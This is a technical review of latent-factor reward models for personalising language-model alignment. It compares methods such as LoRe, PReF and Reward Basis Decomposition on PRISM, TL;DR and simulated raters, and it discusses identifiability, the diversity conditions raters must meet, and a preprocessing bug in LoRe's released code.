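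This is a matrix of the same shape as $V$. If the raters' weights stay fixed, one training step adds $\eta\,\sigma(-m)(h_c - h_r)\,w_u^\top$ to $V$. Another rater, $v$, scores a new response at $h_{\text{new}}^\top V w_v$, so that score changes by

$$\Delta r_{\text{new}}(v) = \eta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot h_{\text{new}}^\top(h_c - h_r) \cdot w_u^\top w_v.$$

The two similarities multiply, so rater $u$'s choice has a large effect on rater $v$'s score only if the new response resembles one of the two judged responses more than the other and the two raters have similar weights. Ana's weights have a dot product of 1.25 with themselves and 0.75 with Chloe's, so a comparison by Ana moves Chloe's scores 60 per cent as far as Ana's. It has no effect on the scores of a rater with weights $(0.5, 1)$, and it moves those of a rater with weights $(-1, 0.5)$ in the opposite direction.

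A pooled model is the special case in which every rater has the same weights. The factor $w_u^\top w_v$ is then the same for any two raters, so the model treats all raters as equally similar.

A rater's weights can be negative, as in GroupLens, and this carries the same risk of reversing a sound judgement. Unlike GroupLens, factor models can compare raters who have never judged the same pair, because they fit each rater's weights to the representations of whatever that rater saw. They can therefore be used on PRISM.

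In practice, training also changes the weights. When rater $u$ makes a comparison, $w_u$ moves by $\eta\,\sigma(-m)\,V^\top(h_c - h_r)$, and rater $u$'s own score for a new response changes by

$$\eta \cdot \sigma(-m) \cdot (V^\top h_{\text{new}})^\top\, V^\top(h_c - h_r).$$

No other rater's scores change this way. The similarity between responses now depends only on their $K$ basis scores, so two responses count as the same if they differ only in ways the basis doesn't capture. For a rater added after training, $V$ is usually frozen and only that rater's weights change. The new rater then benefits from earlier raters' comparisons through the basis but contributes nothing to it.

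### Finding a new rater's weights

If a new rater has made four comparisons and the basis has five directions, there is almost always a set of weights that predicts all four choices correctly. Doubling those weights raises the predicted probability of every choice, so the loss has no minimum and the weights grow for as long as fitting continues. Fitting therefore needs some way to limit the weights, and the published methods differ mainly in how they do this.

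Two designs from 2024 came first. In variational preference learning (VPL), by Poddar and colleagues, an encoder network converts a rater's comparisons into a list of numbers. A second network computes the score from this list and the response's representation. A new rater needs no fitting, because the encoder computes the list from their comparisons. PAL, by Chen and colleagues, describes each rater by an ideal point and ranks responses by how close they are to it. The ideal point is a mixture of a few prototype points, so the method fits only the proportions for a new rater. Bose and colleagues show that a version of PAL that scores with a dot product is a special case of the factor model.

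LoRe requires the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one, so a rater's score is a weighted average of the basis scores. Bose and colleagues take representations from an existing, frozen reward model and train only the basis and the weights. They average the loss over each rater's comparisons before summing across raters, so every rater counts equally, however many comparisons they make. For a new rater, they freeze the basis and find the weights that minimise the loss under the same constraints.

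*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) allows weights of any size and sign but penalises their squares. Because the score multiplies the weights by the basis, the loss has many local minima, and training from different random starts gives models of uneven quality. To address this, the paper's method, PReF, starts from a singular value decomposition (SVD) of the table of choices, a standard way of finding the short lists whose products best approximate a table. Training then refines those lists. The SVD step needs several raters to judge each pair, so PReF cannot be used on PRISM in its original form.

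PReF also chooses which questions to ask a new rater. If two responses differ by $d$ in their basis scores, the uncertainty about the rater's margin between them is proportional to $\sqrt{d^\top H^{-1} d}$, where $H$ is the Hessian of that rater's penalised loss. Influence functions use the same measure of curvature. PReF finds the direction in which this uncertainty is largest and generates two responses that differ along it. In simulations, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 chosen at random.

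Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind independently proposed the same architecture in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025). They also leave the weights unconstrained. For a new rater, they fit the weights by logistic regression on the basis scores, using 10 to 50 comparisons. They also derived an error bound that depends on the number of raters, which is relevant to the effects of pooling.

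LoRe and PReF estimate a new rater's weights from that rater's comparisons alone. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, argue that this ignores what people have in common. They return to an encoder, which they train on all raters, so it can learn which combinations of weights are usual. It turns each comparison $i$ into a normal distribution with mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in each dimension of a preference space, then merges these distributions:

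$$\mu_u = \frac{\sum_i \mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}, \qquad \sigma_u^2 = \frac{1}{\sum_i 1/\sigma_i^2}.$$

Comparisons that the encoder treats as informative have a small $\sigma_i$ and count for more. Each basis direction has its own distribution in the same space as the rater's, and a softmax gives more weight to directions whose distributions are closer to the rater's. Computing the weights takes less than a millisecond, while methods that fit them take about a tenth of a second.

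Lee and colleagues present $\sigma_u$ as a measure of uncertainty that rises when a rater has made few choices or has varied tastes. The formula supports the claim about few choices better than the one about varied tastes. Each added comparison makes $\sigma_u$ smaller, whether or not its mean agrees with the others. A rater whose choices conflict gets a larger $\sigma_u$ only if the encoder treats the individual comparisons as less informative.

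Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, keep the weights close to a learned starting point, $w_0$. Their method, meta reward modelling, trains by simulating the arrival of new raters. In each round, it uses a tenth of a rater's comparisons to move the weights one gradient step from $w_0$, then adjusts both $w_0$ and the basis to reduce the loss on the other nine-tenths. Raters whose loss stays high after the step count for more in this adjustment. For a new rater, the weights also start at $w_0$ and usually move a single step.

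| Method | Rater weights | How a new rater gets them | Comparisons from the new rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | non-negative, sum to one | constrained fit | about 4 on PRISM, 9 in simulation, 50 on summaries |
| PReF | any, with a penalty on size | penalised fit to chosen questions | 5 to 20 in most tests |
| Reward features | any | logistic regression | 10 to 50 |
| Variational factorisation | positive, sum to one | encoder, no fitting | 1 to 9 in the test of small samples |
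| Meta reward modelling | any | one gradient step from a learned start | half of each person's few PRISM conversations, 50 on summaries |

### Results with simulated raters

The largest reported gains come from simulated raters. PersonalLLM contains about 10,400 prompts with eight responses each, all scored by ten reward models. Bose and colleagues used it to make 2,000 artificial raters by taking randomly weighted averages of the ten models' scores. They trained on 45 comparisons from each of 1,000 raters and gave the model nine from each of the other 1,000. In the most diverse setting, where nearly every rater follows one of the ten reward models, LoRe correctly predicted 93.3 per cent of the new raters' choices, compared with 86.4 per cent for a pooled model.

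This is an easy test for LoRe. The artificial raters' weights are non-negative and sum to one, as LoRe assumes. Each comparison also pairs a rater's favourite response with their least favourite, which makes the margins as wide as possible. Even so, LoRe lost its advantage when Lee and colleagues ran the same kind of simulation with a smaller backbone and trained all of it. LoRe scored 88.6 per cent on new raters, below the pooled model's 90.5, while their own variational method scored 95.1.

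Shenfeld and colleagues used language models to simulate raters. In one dataset, each of 84 raters had two of 14 traits, such as a taste for concise answers. In another, language models added 50 judgements per prompt to PRISM to give the SVD overlapping choices. PReF overtook the pooled model after about five answers from a new rater. With 5, 10 and 20 answers, it scored 77, 83 and 85 per cent on the first dataset, compared with 78, 80 and 80 for VPL and 56, 59 and 61 for PAL. Shenfeld and colleagues describe these figures as AUC in the text but as win rates in the table's caption.

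Barreto and colleagues used a simulation to compare two ways of learning the basis. They defined 13 measurable features of a response, such as its length and number of adverbs, and simulated raters who like or dislike each feature. They did not give the model the list of features. With 32 learned directions and ten comparisons from each of 500 new raters, the model predicted about 70 per cent of the raters' choices. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, given the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

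Barreto and colleagues also refitted only the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model to each new rater, which brought no improvement over the pooled model. They conclude that training without rater identity doesn't produce the features needed to tell people apart. That is plausible, since when half the raters like a trait and half dislike it, their preferences nearly cancel out in pooled training. But the refitted layer has a weight for every entry of the representation, far more than 32, and ten comparisons are very few for fitting so many. The test therefore doesn't show whether refitting failed because of the features' quality or their number.

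In another experiment, the same team used existing reward models as the raters, eight for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. They trained on all but one rater, then predicted the remaining rater's preferences from 50 comparisons. Their model matched or beat the pooled one in most cases. They had first removed every pair on which two or fewer reward models disagreed with the majority, so the test covers only the more contested pairs.

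### Results with real raters

Three of the five methods have reported accuracies for real people whose choices were not used to train the basis. The tests use PRISM and TL;DR, the second of which consists of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. After filtering, TL;DR has only 40 raters, but each judged thousands of pairs. The figures below come from each method's own paper.

| Method | Data | Pooled model | Factor model |
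|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe | TL;DR | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| Variational factorisation | TL;DR | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Meta reward modelling | TL;DR | 68.2% | 69.5% |
| LoRe | PRISM | 61.0% | 71.0% |
| Variational factorisation | PRISM | 60.2% | 61.6% |
| Meta reward modelling | PRISM | 64.2% | 64.9% |

The gains on TL;DR are between 1.3 and 2.4 points. On PRISM they are about a point, except for LoRe's reported gain of ten points from about four comparisons per person. That would be a remarkable gain from so few comparisons, but neither later team reproduced it. Cai and colleagues got 63.1 per cent for LoRe on PRISM's new raters, and Lee and colleagues got 59.7, both slightly below their own pooled models. The next section describes tests that are relevant to this discrepancy.

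The figures for meta reward modelling use representations from the same version of the Skywork reward model as most of the methods it was compared with. A newer version raised its accuracy to 65.2 per cent on PRISM and 69.8 per cent on TL;DR, but that increase comes from the representations, not from modelling raters. It is also unclear how much of the remaining gain on PRISM comes from personal weights. Cai and colleagues used a step size of 0.001 there, so a single step hardly changes a rater's scores unless the basis scores are large. Training through simulated arrivals may instead have raised accuracy by producing a better shared model.

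The extra emphasis on difficult raters was meant to help people with unusual tastes. With it, accuracy for the worst-served tenth of new PRISM raters rose from 37.2 to 37.9 per cent, which is within the variation between runs. Each rater has only a few test conversations, so some of these people are probably in the bottom tenth by chance.

Latent-factor models can also improve calibration. Lee and colleagues checked whether choices to which the model gives a probability of, say, 0.8 really occur 80 per cent of the time. On PRISM, the average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 8.4 percentage points for the pooled model and 2.7 for theirs. This is partly because their loss shrinks the margin when the basis directions give conflicting scores for a pair, which makes the predictions less confident. A pooled model's predictions could be made less confident too, so the improvement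 need not come from information about the rater.

PReF is the only one of the five methods whose developers had people judge new responses personalised to them. Shenfeld and colleagues recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 choices, and used those weights to rewrite GPT-4o's answers. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred the rewritten answer 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 57 to 77. The basis came from the simulated raters, but it carried over to real people at least to some extent. The study had no group that received answers rewritten to the average volunteer's taste. If most volunteers preferred, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, rewriting with a single set of weights for everyone might have won just as often.

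### Why the directions have no fixed meaning

It is tempting to read the columns of a trained basis as the things people care about. The difficulty, which Shenfeld and colleagues met as a problem in training, is that many bases make identical predictions. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$h^\top V w_u = h^\top (V R^{-1})(R\,w_u),$$

so a model with basis $VR^{-1}$ and weights $Rw_u$ gives every rater the same scores as before.

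In the earlier example, the two directions were accuracy and length, but Ana's taste (accuracy minus half of length) and Chloe's (accuracy plus half of length) would work equally well. Ana's weights then become $(1, 0)$ and Chloe's $(0, 1)$, and the pair's difference becomes $(-0.2, 1.0)$. The margins are still −0.2 for Ana and 1.0 for Chloe, so their choices cannot distinguish between the two descriptions. Comparisons can determine each rater's reward function and the set of functions that the basis can produce, but not its individual columns.

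The similarity between raters also changes, with the dot product of Ana's and Chloe's weights falling from 0.75 in the first basis to 0 in the second. Under the update rule, a comparison by Ana would therefore affect Chloe's scores in the first model but not in the second, even though the two models made the same predictions beforehand. How far one rater's choices affect another's scores thus depends partly on where training started. After training, raters are better compared by the scores they would give to a common set of responses, because those scores are the same in every equivalent basis.

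PReF's penalty on the weights keeps their size from drifting, but it doesn't determine the rotation of the basis, because rotating a weight vector doesn't change its length. To interpret the learned basis, Shenfeld and colleagues found the directions along which the scores varied most and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at each end. One of the labels, "Informal vs. Formal", was close to a trait they had built into the simulated raters, which confirms that the basis covered that trait. With real raters, there would be no list of built-in traits to check the labels against.

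### What non-negative weights leave out

Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one rules out many of these equivalent bases, but it also limits the preferences the model can represent. Each rater's margin is then a weighted average of the margins on the basis scores. If the basis is accuracy and length, A leads B by 0.4 on accuracy and 1.2 on length, so every rater's margin must lie between those numbers, and their probability of picking A must be between 0.60 and 0.77. The model therefore can't represent Ana's probability of 0.45. In general, if all the basis scores favour one response, the model must predict that every rater will favour it.

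Training can avoid this by choosing a different basis. If the directions are Ana's taste and Chloe's, both raters fit easily. More generally, if unconstrained weights need $K$ directions to describe a finite group of raters, weights that are non-negative and sum to one need at most $K+1$, because $K+1$ sufficiently extreme reward functions can always surround the whole group. For the same reason, the constraint doesn't determine the basis. If every rater lies between Ana and Chloe, any more extreme pair of functions on the same line works as well.

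New raters are harder to model because the basis is already frozen. Someone who dislikes length twice as much as Ana has weights of $(1, -1)$ in the original basis, a margin of −0.8 and a probability of 0.31 of picking A. A model that can only mix Ana's and Chloe's tastes can't predict a probability below Ana's 0.45. The fixed sum also limits how decisive a rater the model can represent. If two people have the same taste but one chooses far more consistently, their weights should have the same proportions but different sizes, and an average can't always produce both sets of weights. However, the constraint also prevents absurdly large weights when the model has only four comparisons to fit.

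### How varied the raters must be

The gradient for the basis contains the factor $w_u^\top$, so training changes a direction only through raters who put some weight on it. If no rater in the data likes or dislikes a trait, their choices contain no information about how to score it.

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, turns this into a formal condition. Let $G$ be the average of $w_u w_u^\top$ over the raters, and suppose that a learned basis misjudges a response's basis scores by $g$. The average squared error in the raters' own scores is then

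$$g^\top G\, g = \mathbb{E}_u\big[(w_u^\top g)^2\big].$$

If every rater had weights $(1, 0)$, an error in the second basis score would add nothing to this quantity, and no amount of data from those raters would expose it. A population made up equally of Anas and Chloes gives

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix},$$

so an error of 1 in the length score adds 0.25, which shows up in their choices. The errors that matter are those that could change which response is best for somebody. Kang's condition is that the raters' weights must span all the directions in which such errors can occur.

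According to the theorem, this condition is necessary and sufficient for learning at the fastest possible rates. Performance is measured by regret, the total score that people lose because the system does not recommend their best response. If the condition holds, even a simple system that always acts on its current best estimate keeps its regret below a fixed limit, however long it runs. If the condition fails, the regret of every method in a broad class grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds. For learning from a fixed dataset, the number of comparisons needed to reach an error of $\varepsilon$ grows only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ when the condition holds.

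The proof assumes that real preferences have the factor form and that each rater's best response beats the next best by some minimum amount. Two near-identical answers would break the second assumption, and Kang suggests treating differences too small to notice as ties. The theorem also concerns a fixed set of raters, and a new rater may care about something that none of them cared about. Transfer learning has a similar problem, since the training tasks must be varied enough to cover what later tasks need.

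Simulated raters meet the condition almost by construction, since researchers give them different tastes. For real raters, the number of directions that improve predictions gives some indication of whether they meet it. With only one direction, all raters with a positive weight rank responses identically, so a model needs at least two to represent differences in taste among them. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues found that a second direction improved performance slightly and further directions brought no noticeable gain. With simulated judgements on PRISM's prompts, Shenfeld and colleagues found that performance kept improving up to about six directions. However, they had 40 comparisons from each new rater, while PRISM's real raters supply only a handful each. Real tastes may vary along fewer directions than simulated ones, or they may vary just as much but PRISM has too few choices per person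 to show it.

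## Tests of whether rater-specific terms improve predictions

LoRe's developers reported a gain of ten points on PRISM from modelling individual raters, but two later teams found that the same method did slightly worse than a pooled model. Comparing a personalised model with a pretrained one can't settle this conflict, because any model trained on PRISM will probably get better at predicting PRISM's raters by learning what they have in common. Rater-specific terms help only if they improve predictions beyond that shared gain.

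### Own, shared and borrowed directions

In a latent-factor model, the basis and a rater's weights together define a direction in representation space, and responses further along it score higher. A researcher can predict Ana's held-out choices using the direction fitted to her, the one fitted to another rater (Ben), or the one fitted to all raters. If Ana's direction does no better than Ben's, the model has learned nothing specific to her. If it beats Ben's but not the shared one, the model has learned something about her, but too inaccurately to be useful.

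A rough calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that each of Ana's true margins is the sum of a shared part and an individual part, which are independent and normally distributed. The individual part is $\rho$ times as large as the shared part, measured by standard deviation. Fitting it from limited data adds an error that is $\nu$ times as large as the shared part. For small margins, the logistic function is close to the straight line $\sigma(m) \approx \tfrac12 + \tfrac{m}{4}$. The expected lead over guessing, as a multiple of the shared direction's lead, is then

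$$\text{own: } \frac{1+\rho^2}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2+\nu^2}}, \qquad \text{another rater's: } \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+\rho^2+\nu^2}}.$$

Ana's own direction beats Ben's whenever $\rho$ is above zero, however large the error. It beats the shared direction only if $\nu^2 < \rho^2(1+\rho^2)$. For small $\rho$, the error must therefore be smaller than the individual part. The table gives the gains with no error when the shared direction predicts 67 per cent of choices.

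| Size of the individual part ($\rho$) | Own direction over the shared one | Own direction over another rater's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 points | 1.0 points |
| 0.5 | 2.0 points | 3.8 points |
| 1 | 7.0 points | 12.0 points |

When individual tastes are a quarter as strong as the shared one, accounting for them raises prediction accuracy by only half a point. It changes which response is predicted to win mainly when the two responses score similarly, and in those cases the rater's choice is close to random.

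### Reward Basis Decomposition

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, built a latent-factor model around this comparison. It splits each rater's weights into a part that all raters share, $\bar w$, and a deviation, $\delta_u$:

$$r(x,y,u) = h^\top V(\bar w + \delta_u).$$

Setting every $\delta_u$ to zero leaves a pooled reward model, so the difference in accuracy between the full and pooled models measures how much the individual terms contribute. Unlike LoRe's weights, the individual terms can be negative. Training minimises the usual loss plus two penalties, $\lambda_{\text{pop}}\lVert V\bar w\rVert^2$ and $\lambda_\delta$ times the average of $\lVert V\delta_u\rVert^2$ over raters. The penalty on deviations also makes the split between $\bar w$ and $\delta_u$ meaningful, because without it one could move a preference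 common to everyone from $\bar w$ into each $\delta_u$ without changing any prediction.

The main test used 200 raters from the English part of Community Alignment, with a median of 225 pairs each. The representations came from a frozen Skywork reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers held out a fifth of the conversation turns for testing and another fifth for tuning, and repeated the training with five random seeds.

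The Skywork model's own head ranked 64.0 per cent of the held-out pairs correctly. With five or more basis directions, the new method scored 3.0 points higher, at 67 per cent, and LoRe, trained on the same data, scored 3.2 points lower, at about 61 per cent. LoRe had overfitted, with 99.5 per cent accuracy on its training pairs compared with 72.5 per cent for the new method. With a single direction, LoRe's constraint gives every rater the same weight, which makes it a pooled model, and it came within 0.4 points of the Skywork head.

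All of the new method's gain came from the shared direction. The individual terms changed accuracy by −0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points. To check whether the penalty had suppressed these terms, Eldagla and colleagues tried nine penalty strengths from 0 to 16, and none produced a gain. The individual terms also didn't help for the 141 raters with at least 200 pairs or the 37 with at least 250.

By the calculation above, individual tastes half as strong as the shared one should have added about two points if the model had estimated them well, but tastes a quarter as strong could have gone undetected. The checks on the penalty also leave some doubt. Tuning selected a penalty strength of 10, the highest value in its grid, and the fitted directions of individual raters were close to the shared one, so they could hardly have changed many predictions. With no penalty, the split between shared and individual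 terms is arbitrary, so removing the individual terms is a less clean test.

To test how well the shared direction transfers between people, the researchers also divided all 941 raters with at least 100 pairs into two halves and fitted a direction to each. One half's direction predicted 67.0 per cent of the other half's held-out choices, compared with 67.2 per cent for the other half's own direction. Length doesn't explain this accuracy, since always picking the response with more words would have been right only 50.8 per cent of the time.

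On PRISM, the test covered 1,029 raters and 15,754 held-out pairs, a median of 15 per rater. The shared direction reached 63.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 59.0 for the Skywork head. A rater's own direction predicted their choices no better than the direction of another rater picked at random.

Individual terms ought to work well for new raters, because the shared part of the model is already fitted and each deviation only has to fit one person. The researchers fitted the model to 140 of the 200 Community Alignment raters, froze $V$ and $\bar w$, and learned only $\delta_u$ for the other 60.

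| Comparisons from each new rater | Shared direction alone | With an individual term | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The individual term lowered accuracy at every sample size, by about as much as results varied between the three runs, as expected when the error in that term outweighs its signal. The shared direction beat the Skywork head by 2.9 points on these 60 people, although it was not trained on any of their choices.

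### Preferences planted in the data

A method might find no individual preferences even when they exist, because it can't detect them. To check for this, Eldagla and colleagues created 60 artificial raters, each of whom likes some of ten traits and dislikes others. All of them judged the same pool of 1,200 responses written by Claude Opus 4.6. Raters made opposite choices on 37 per cent of the pairs. In one run, a single direction for everyone predicted 52 per cent of choices on unseen prompts, while raters' own directions predicted 91 per cent. Over four runs, raters' own directions predicted their choices better than other raters' directions did, by 40 percentage points on average.

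The second control used the real representations from PRISM. The researchers removed any existing preference along one direction and planted a signal there, with opposite signs for two groups of raters. The signal was half as long as the typical difference between two responses' representations. With 15 comparisons per rater, overall accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. Raters' own directions reached 88 per cent, and a shared direction reached 57. Without the planted signal, raters' own directions scored 54 per cent, below the shared direction's 57.

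These controls rule out a broken method, but the differences they plant are very large. If the length of a difference were spread evenly over the representation's 4,096 dimensions, its typical size along any one direction would be 1/64 of the total. The planted signal is 32 times that, and Eldagla and colleagues report no results for signal strengths between this one and zero. The artificial raters' tastes also differ in a simple way. A model with a single basis direction can only keep or reverse one ranking for each rater, yet it got 89 per cent of choices right, so the raters differed mostly in whether they liked or disliked the same thing.

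Eldagla and colleagues limit their conclusion to what the method can recover from these representations and this amount of data. They tested one backbone, 200 raters in the main experiment, and PRISM raters with few comparisons each. The backbone is a pooled reward model, and Barreto and colleagues argue that pooled training doesn't produce the features needed to tell people apart. The results might differ with a backbone trained with rater identity.

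### A formatting error in LoRe's released code

Before comparing the two methods, Eldagla and colleagues had to correct LoRe's published code in two places. Its preprocessing stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected response as a list, so the rejected response reached the backbone with the brackets and quotation marks of a Python list. A model could therefore identify the chosen response from the punctuation, in both the training and held-out data. After the researchers formatted both responses the same way, LoRe's held-out accuracy fell from about 98 per cent to about 59 per cent, no better than the pretrained reward model.

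The code had also used the wrong numbers for the pretrained reward direction. It loaded the model without its score head and took a column from an internal layer instead, so the baseline that LoRe was compared with was not a reward model.

Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's developers indicates that the preprocessing error affected the published accuracies. It is less clear how much it affected each result. The published figure for new PRISM raters was 71 per cent, far below 98 per cent, so the error can't have had its full effect there. The corrected figure is much closer to what the two later teams got for LoRe on PRISM.

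The brackets mark the rejected response for every rater, so a shared direction trained on the same data would have learned to use them too. Comparing LoRe with its own shared part would therefore have shown almost no benefit from individual weights, even at 98 per cent accuracy. In a comparison with a model that never trained on the faulty data, the whole gain would appear to come from personalisation.

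### How far raters disagree

In *When Personalization Meets Reality*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on three datasets that differ greatly in how often raters disagree. P-SOUPS contains simulated raters with opposite tastes in expertise, informativeness and style. For PersonalLLM, the team used eight reward models as raters. The raters in TL;DR are real people, and the team used the five who had made the most comparisons.

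| | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 6 simulated | 8 reward models | 5 people |
| Pairs with any disagreement | 100% | 87% | 49% |
| Pairs where at least 30% of raters oppose the majority | 98% | 16% | 27% |
| Agreement of each rater with the majority | 51–59% | 33–93% | 81–87% |

When raters disagreed strongly, the best and worst methods differed by up to 36 per cent. On TL;DR, nearly all methods, including the pooled reward model, performed about equally well. The exception was a method that retrieved a rater's past choices and put them in a language model's prompt. It performed close to chance on every dataset.

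Dong and colleagues explain this by the "room for personalisation", the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the consistency of individual raters. They estimate that people are at most about 90 per cent consistent. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would get 81 to 87 per cent of each TL;DR rater's choices right, which leaves 3 to 9 points for individual taste. The 81 to 87 per cent range is probably somewhat inflated, because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority. Five people choosing at random would agree with their own majority 69 per cent of the time. But the pooled models in the previous section's tests scored only 60 to 68 per cent on TL;DR, so much of their error must come from failing to predict what most people prefer.

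With many comparisons per rater, training a separate reward model for each person worked well and came second overall. The best method, which learns a vector for each rater together with a shared model, improved on separate models by up to 6 per cent. For a new rater in PersonalLLM, the reward model of the most similar existing rater was only marginally better than the pooled model. Group preference optimisation (GPO), which trains an extra module to infer tastes from a few examples, did much better with 30 to 300 comparisons.

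### Preferences written as criteria

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models can recognise an answer that suits a particular person. It used 2,830 questions, each from a different person, with a list of what that person needed from an answer. For each question, Gemini-3-Flash wrote one answer that met these needs and another that deliberately avoided them. A reward model should score the first answer higher.

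With no information about the person, the best model reached 75.9 per cent accuracy in its best subject area. When Gemini-3-Flash was given the person's criteria, it was right 97.8 to 99.1 per cent of the time. The criteria therefore determine the official answer almost completely, as expected, since the same model wrote the answers to fit them. The hard part is inferring a person's criteria from their past questions.

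The researchers trained five kinds of reward model with and without a description of the rater. The table shows their average accuracy across the three subject areas. SynthesizeMe is a method based on written personas.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B, without | Llama 3.2 3B, with | Llama 3.1 8B, without | Llama 3.1 8B, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 70.4% | 68.5% | 59.2% | 61.1% |
| GPO | 64.0% | 66.1% | 64.3% | 65.3% |
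| VPL | 54.9% | 56.3% | 64.2% | 66.6% |
| PAL | 58.6% | 52.7% | 49.9% | 55.3% |
| SynthesizeMe | 69.3% | 67.1% | 60.2% | 59.9% |

The description helped four of the five methods on the larger backbone but only two on the smaller one. PAL gained the most, but its accuracy without the description was no better than guessing. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model had the best average in the table, using the smaller backbone and no description.

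Ma and colleagues' human checkers scored the chosen answers about 4.9 for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 and the rejected ones between 4.3 and 4.6, although Ma and colleagues say that the two answers differ only in how well they suit the person. Simple classifiers that saw only function words, or only measures such as sentence length and punctuation, picked the right answer 61 to 65 per cent of the time. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence against a stylistic shortcut, but several of the reward models they tested did little better. The benchmark has one question per person and no choices by the people themselves, so it measures how well models infer needs and gives little evidence about whether a rater's past comparisons predict the next one.

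### Other people's examples as a control

He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested whether a prompted language model, rather than a trained reward model, could use a rater's earlier judgements to predict their others. Thirty-two trained raters judged pairs from Anthropic's data for helpfulness or harmlessness, making 100 judgements each per task, and could also answer "neutral". The researchers gave the language model one to eight of a rater's earlier judgements, sometimes with the rater's explanations or a log of their clicks, and had it predict that rater's answers to 60 other pairs.

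In the control, the model saw another rater's examples instead. Accuracy on harmlessness was 47.7 per cent with the rater's own examples and 45.0 with another rater's. On helpfulness, it was 51.5 and 47.1. Both differences are statistically significant, so the examples contained information about the individual rater. Explanations helped most, while the click logs often lowered accuracy. The best recommended setting beat the same model without examples by 9.9 percentage points on harmlessness and 5.8 on helpfulness, but the researchers chose that setting from 64 using the same data they measured it on.

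The gain may have more to do with how raters use the scale than with what they like. Some raters answer "neutral" far more often than others, and for the ten people who did both tasks, how often they did so was strongly correlated between tasks (0.73). Always predicting a rater's own most frequent answer did about as well as the language model. Most reward models are trained on forced choices, where raters can't answer "neutral".

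He and colleagues also looked at the cases, about a fifth of the total, in which a rater disagreed with the majority. The model predicted the rater's answer correctly in 37 per cent of these cases on harmlessness and 36 per cent on helpfulness. They count this as a success because predicting the majority's answer would get none of these cases right, but guessing at random among three answers would get 33 per cent right.

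### PRISM's raters return

In 2025, two years after the original study, Kirk, Liu and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM raters and asked them directly whether personalisation had worked (*PRISM-X*, 2026). They used direct preference optimisation to fine-tune a pooled and a personalised version of Llama 3.1 8B on the PRISM data. The personalised version places ten learned vectors before the prompt, computed from components that all raters share and weights specific to the rater, much like a latent-factor model. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which: these two, the original Llama model, and a version of Llama with a description of the participant in its instructions.

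| | Original | Described in instructions | Pooled fine-tuning | Personalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first responses chosen | 22.0% | 17.7% | 28.5% | 31.8% |
| Rating out of 100, relative to original | 0 | −3.6 | +4.3 | +5.8 |
| Weekly price offered, relative to original | 0 | −$0.22 | +$0.33 | +$0.43 |

Pooled fine-tuning accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in ratings. The personalised version's additional 1.5-point lead was statistically significant, but its leads in first choices and price narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. When participants ranked the models after a full conversation, the two fine-tuned versions did not differ significantly.

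It is also uncertain whether the small lead comes from each person's own data. The personalised version has extra parameters and a different training objective, which might help even with the wrong person's vectors. A model using another rater's ten vectors would have tested this, but none of the four models used them. However, after Kirk and colleagues adjusted for response length, the personalised version kept a significant advantage over the original model, while much of the pooled version's advantage disappeared. The two versions' first responses were equally long on average. The two-year gap is also long, although 92 per cent of participants said the preferences they had written down in 2023 still applied.

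The team then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated participants reproduced the average popularity of the four models almost exactly, but they predicted individual preferences much less accurately. When GPT-4o read a participant's actual conversations, it identified that person's favourite model only 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The participants' own numerical ratings predicted the model they ranked first 69 per cent of the time. When judging those conversations, GPT-4o also ranked the pooled version above the personalised one, the reverse of the human result. When it held its own conversations, it got the order right but picked the participant's favourite only 32 per cent of the time.

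### Training a model on a collaborative reward

A rater-specific score can predict individual choices well and still fail to personalise a model trained on it. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with Amazon products. A small language model recommended products, and a collaborative-filtering model scored them. The scoring model had been trained on customers' purchase histories and then frozen. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the language model to raise these scores.

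The researchers split the score of product $i$ for user $u$ in almost the same way as Reward Basis Decomposition splits a rater's score:

$$r(u,i) = m(i) + \varepsilon(u,i).$$

Here $m(i)$ is the product's average score over many users, and $\varepsilon(u,i)$ is the current user's deviation from it. They trained the language model on the full score and on each part separately, then counted how many different products each resulting model ranked first across all test users. These results are for one of the two ways of encoding products.

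| Training reward | Beauty products | Sports products |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 1,317 | 840 |
| Full score | 837 | 169 |
| Average part only | 32 | 15 |
| User-specific part only | 1,830 | 699 |

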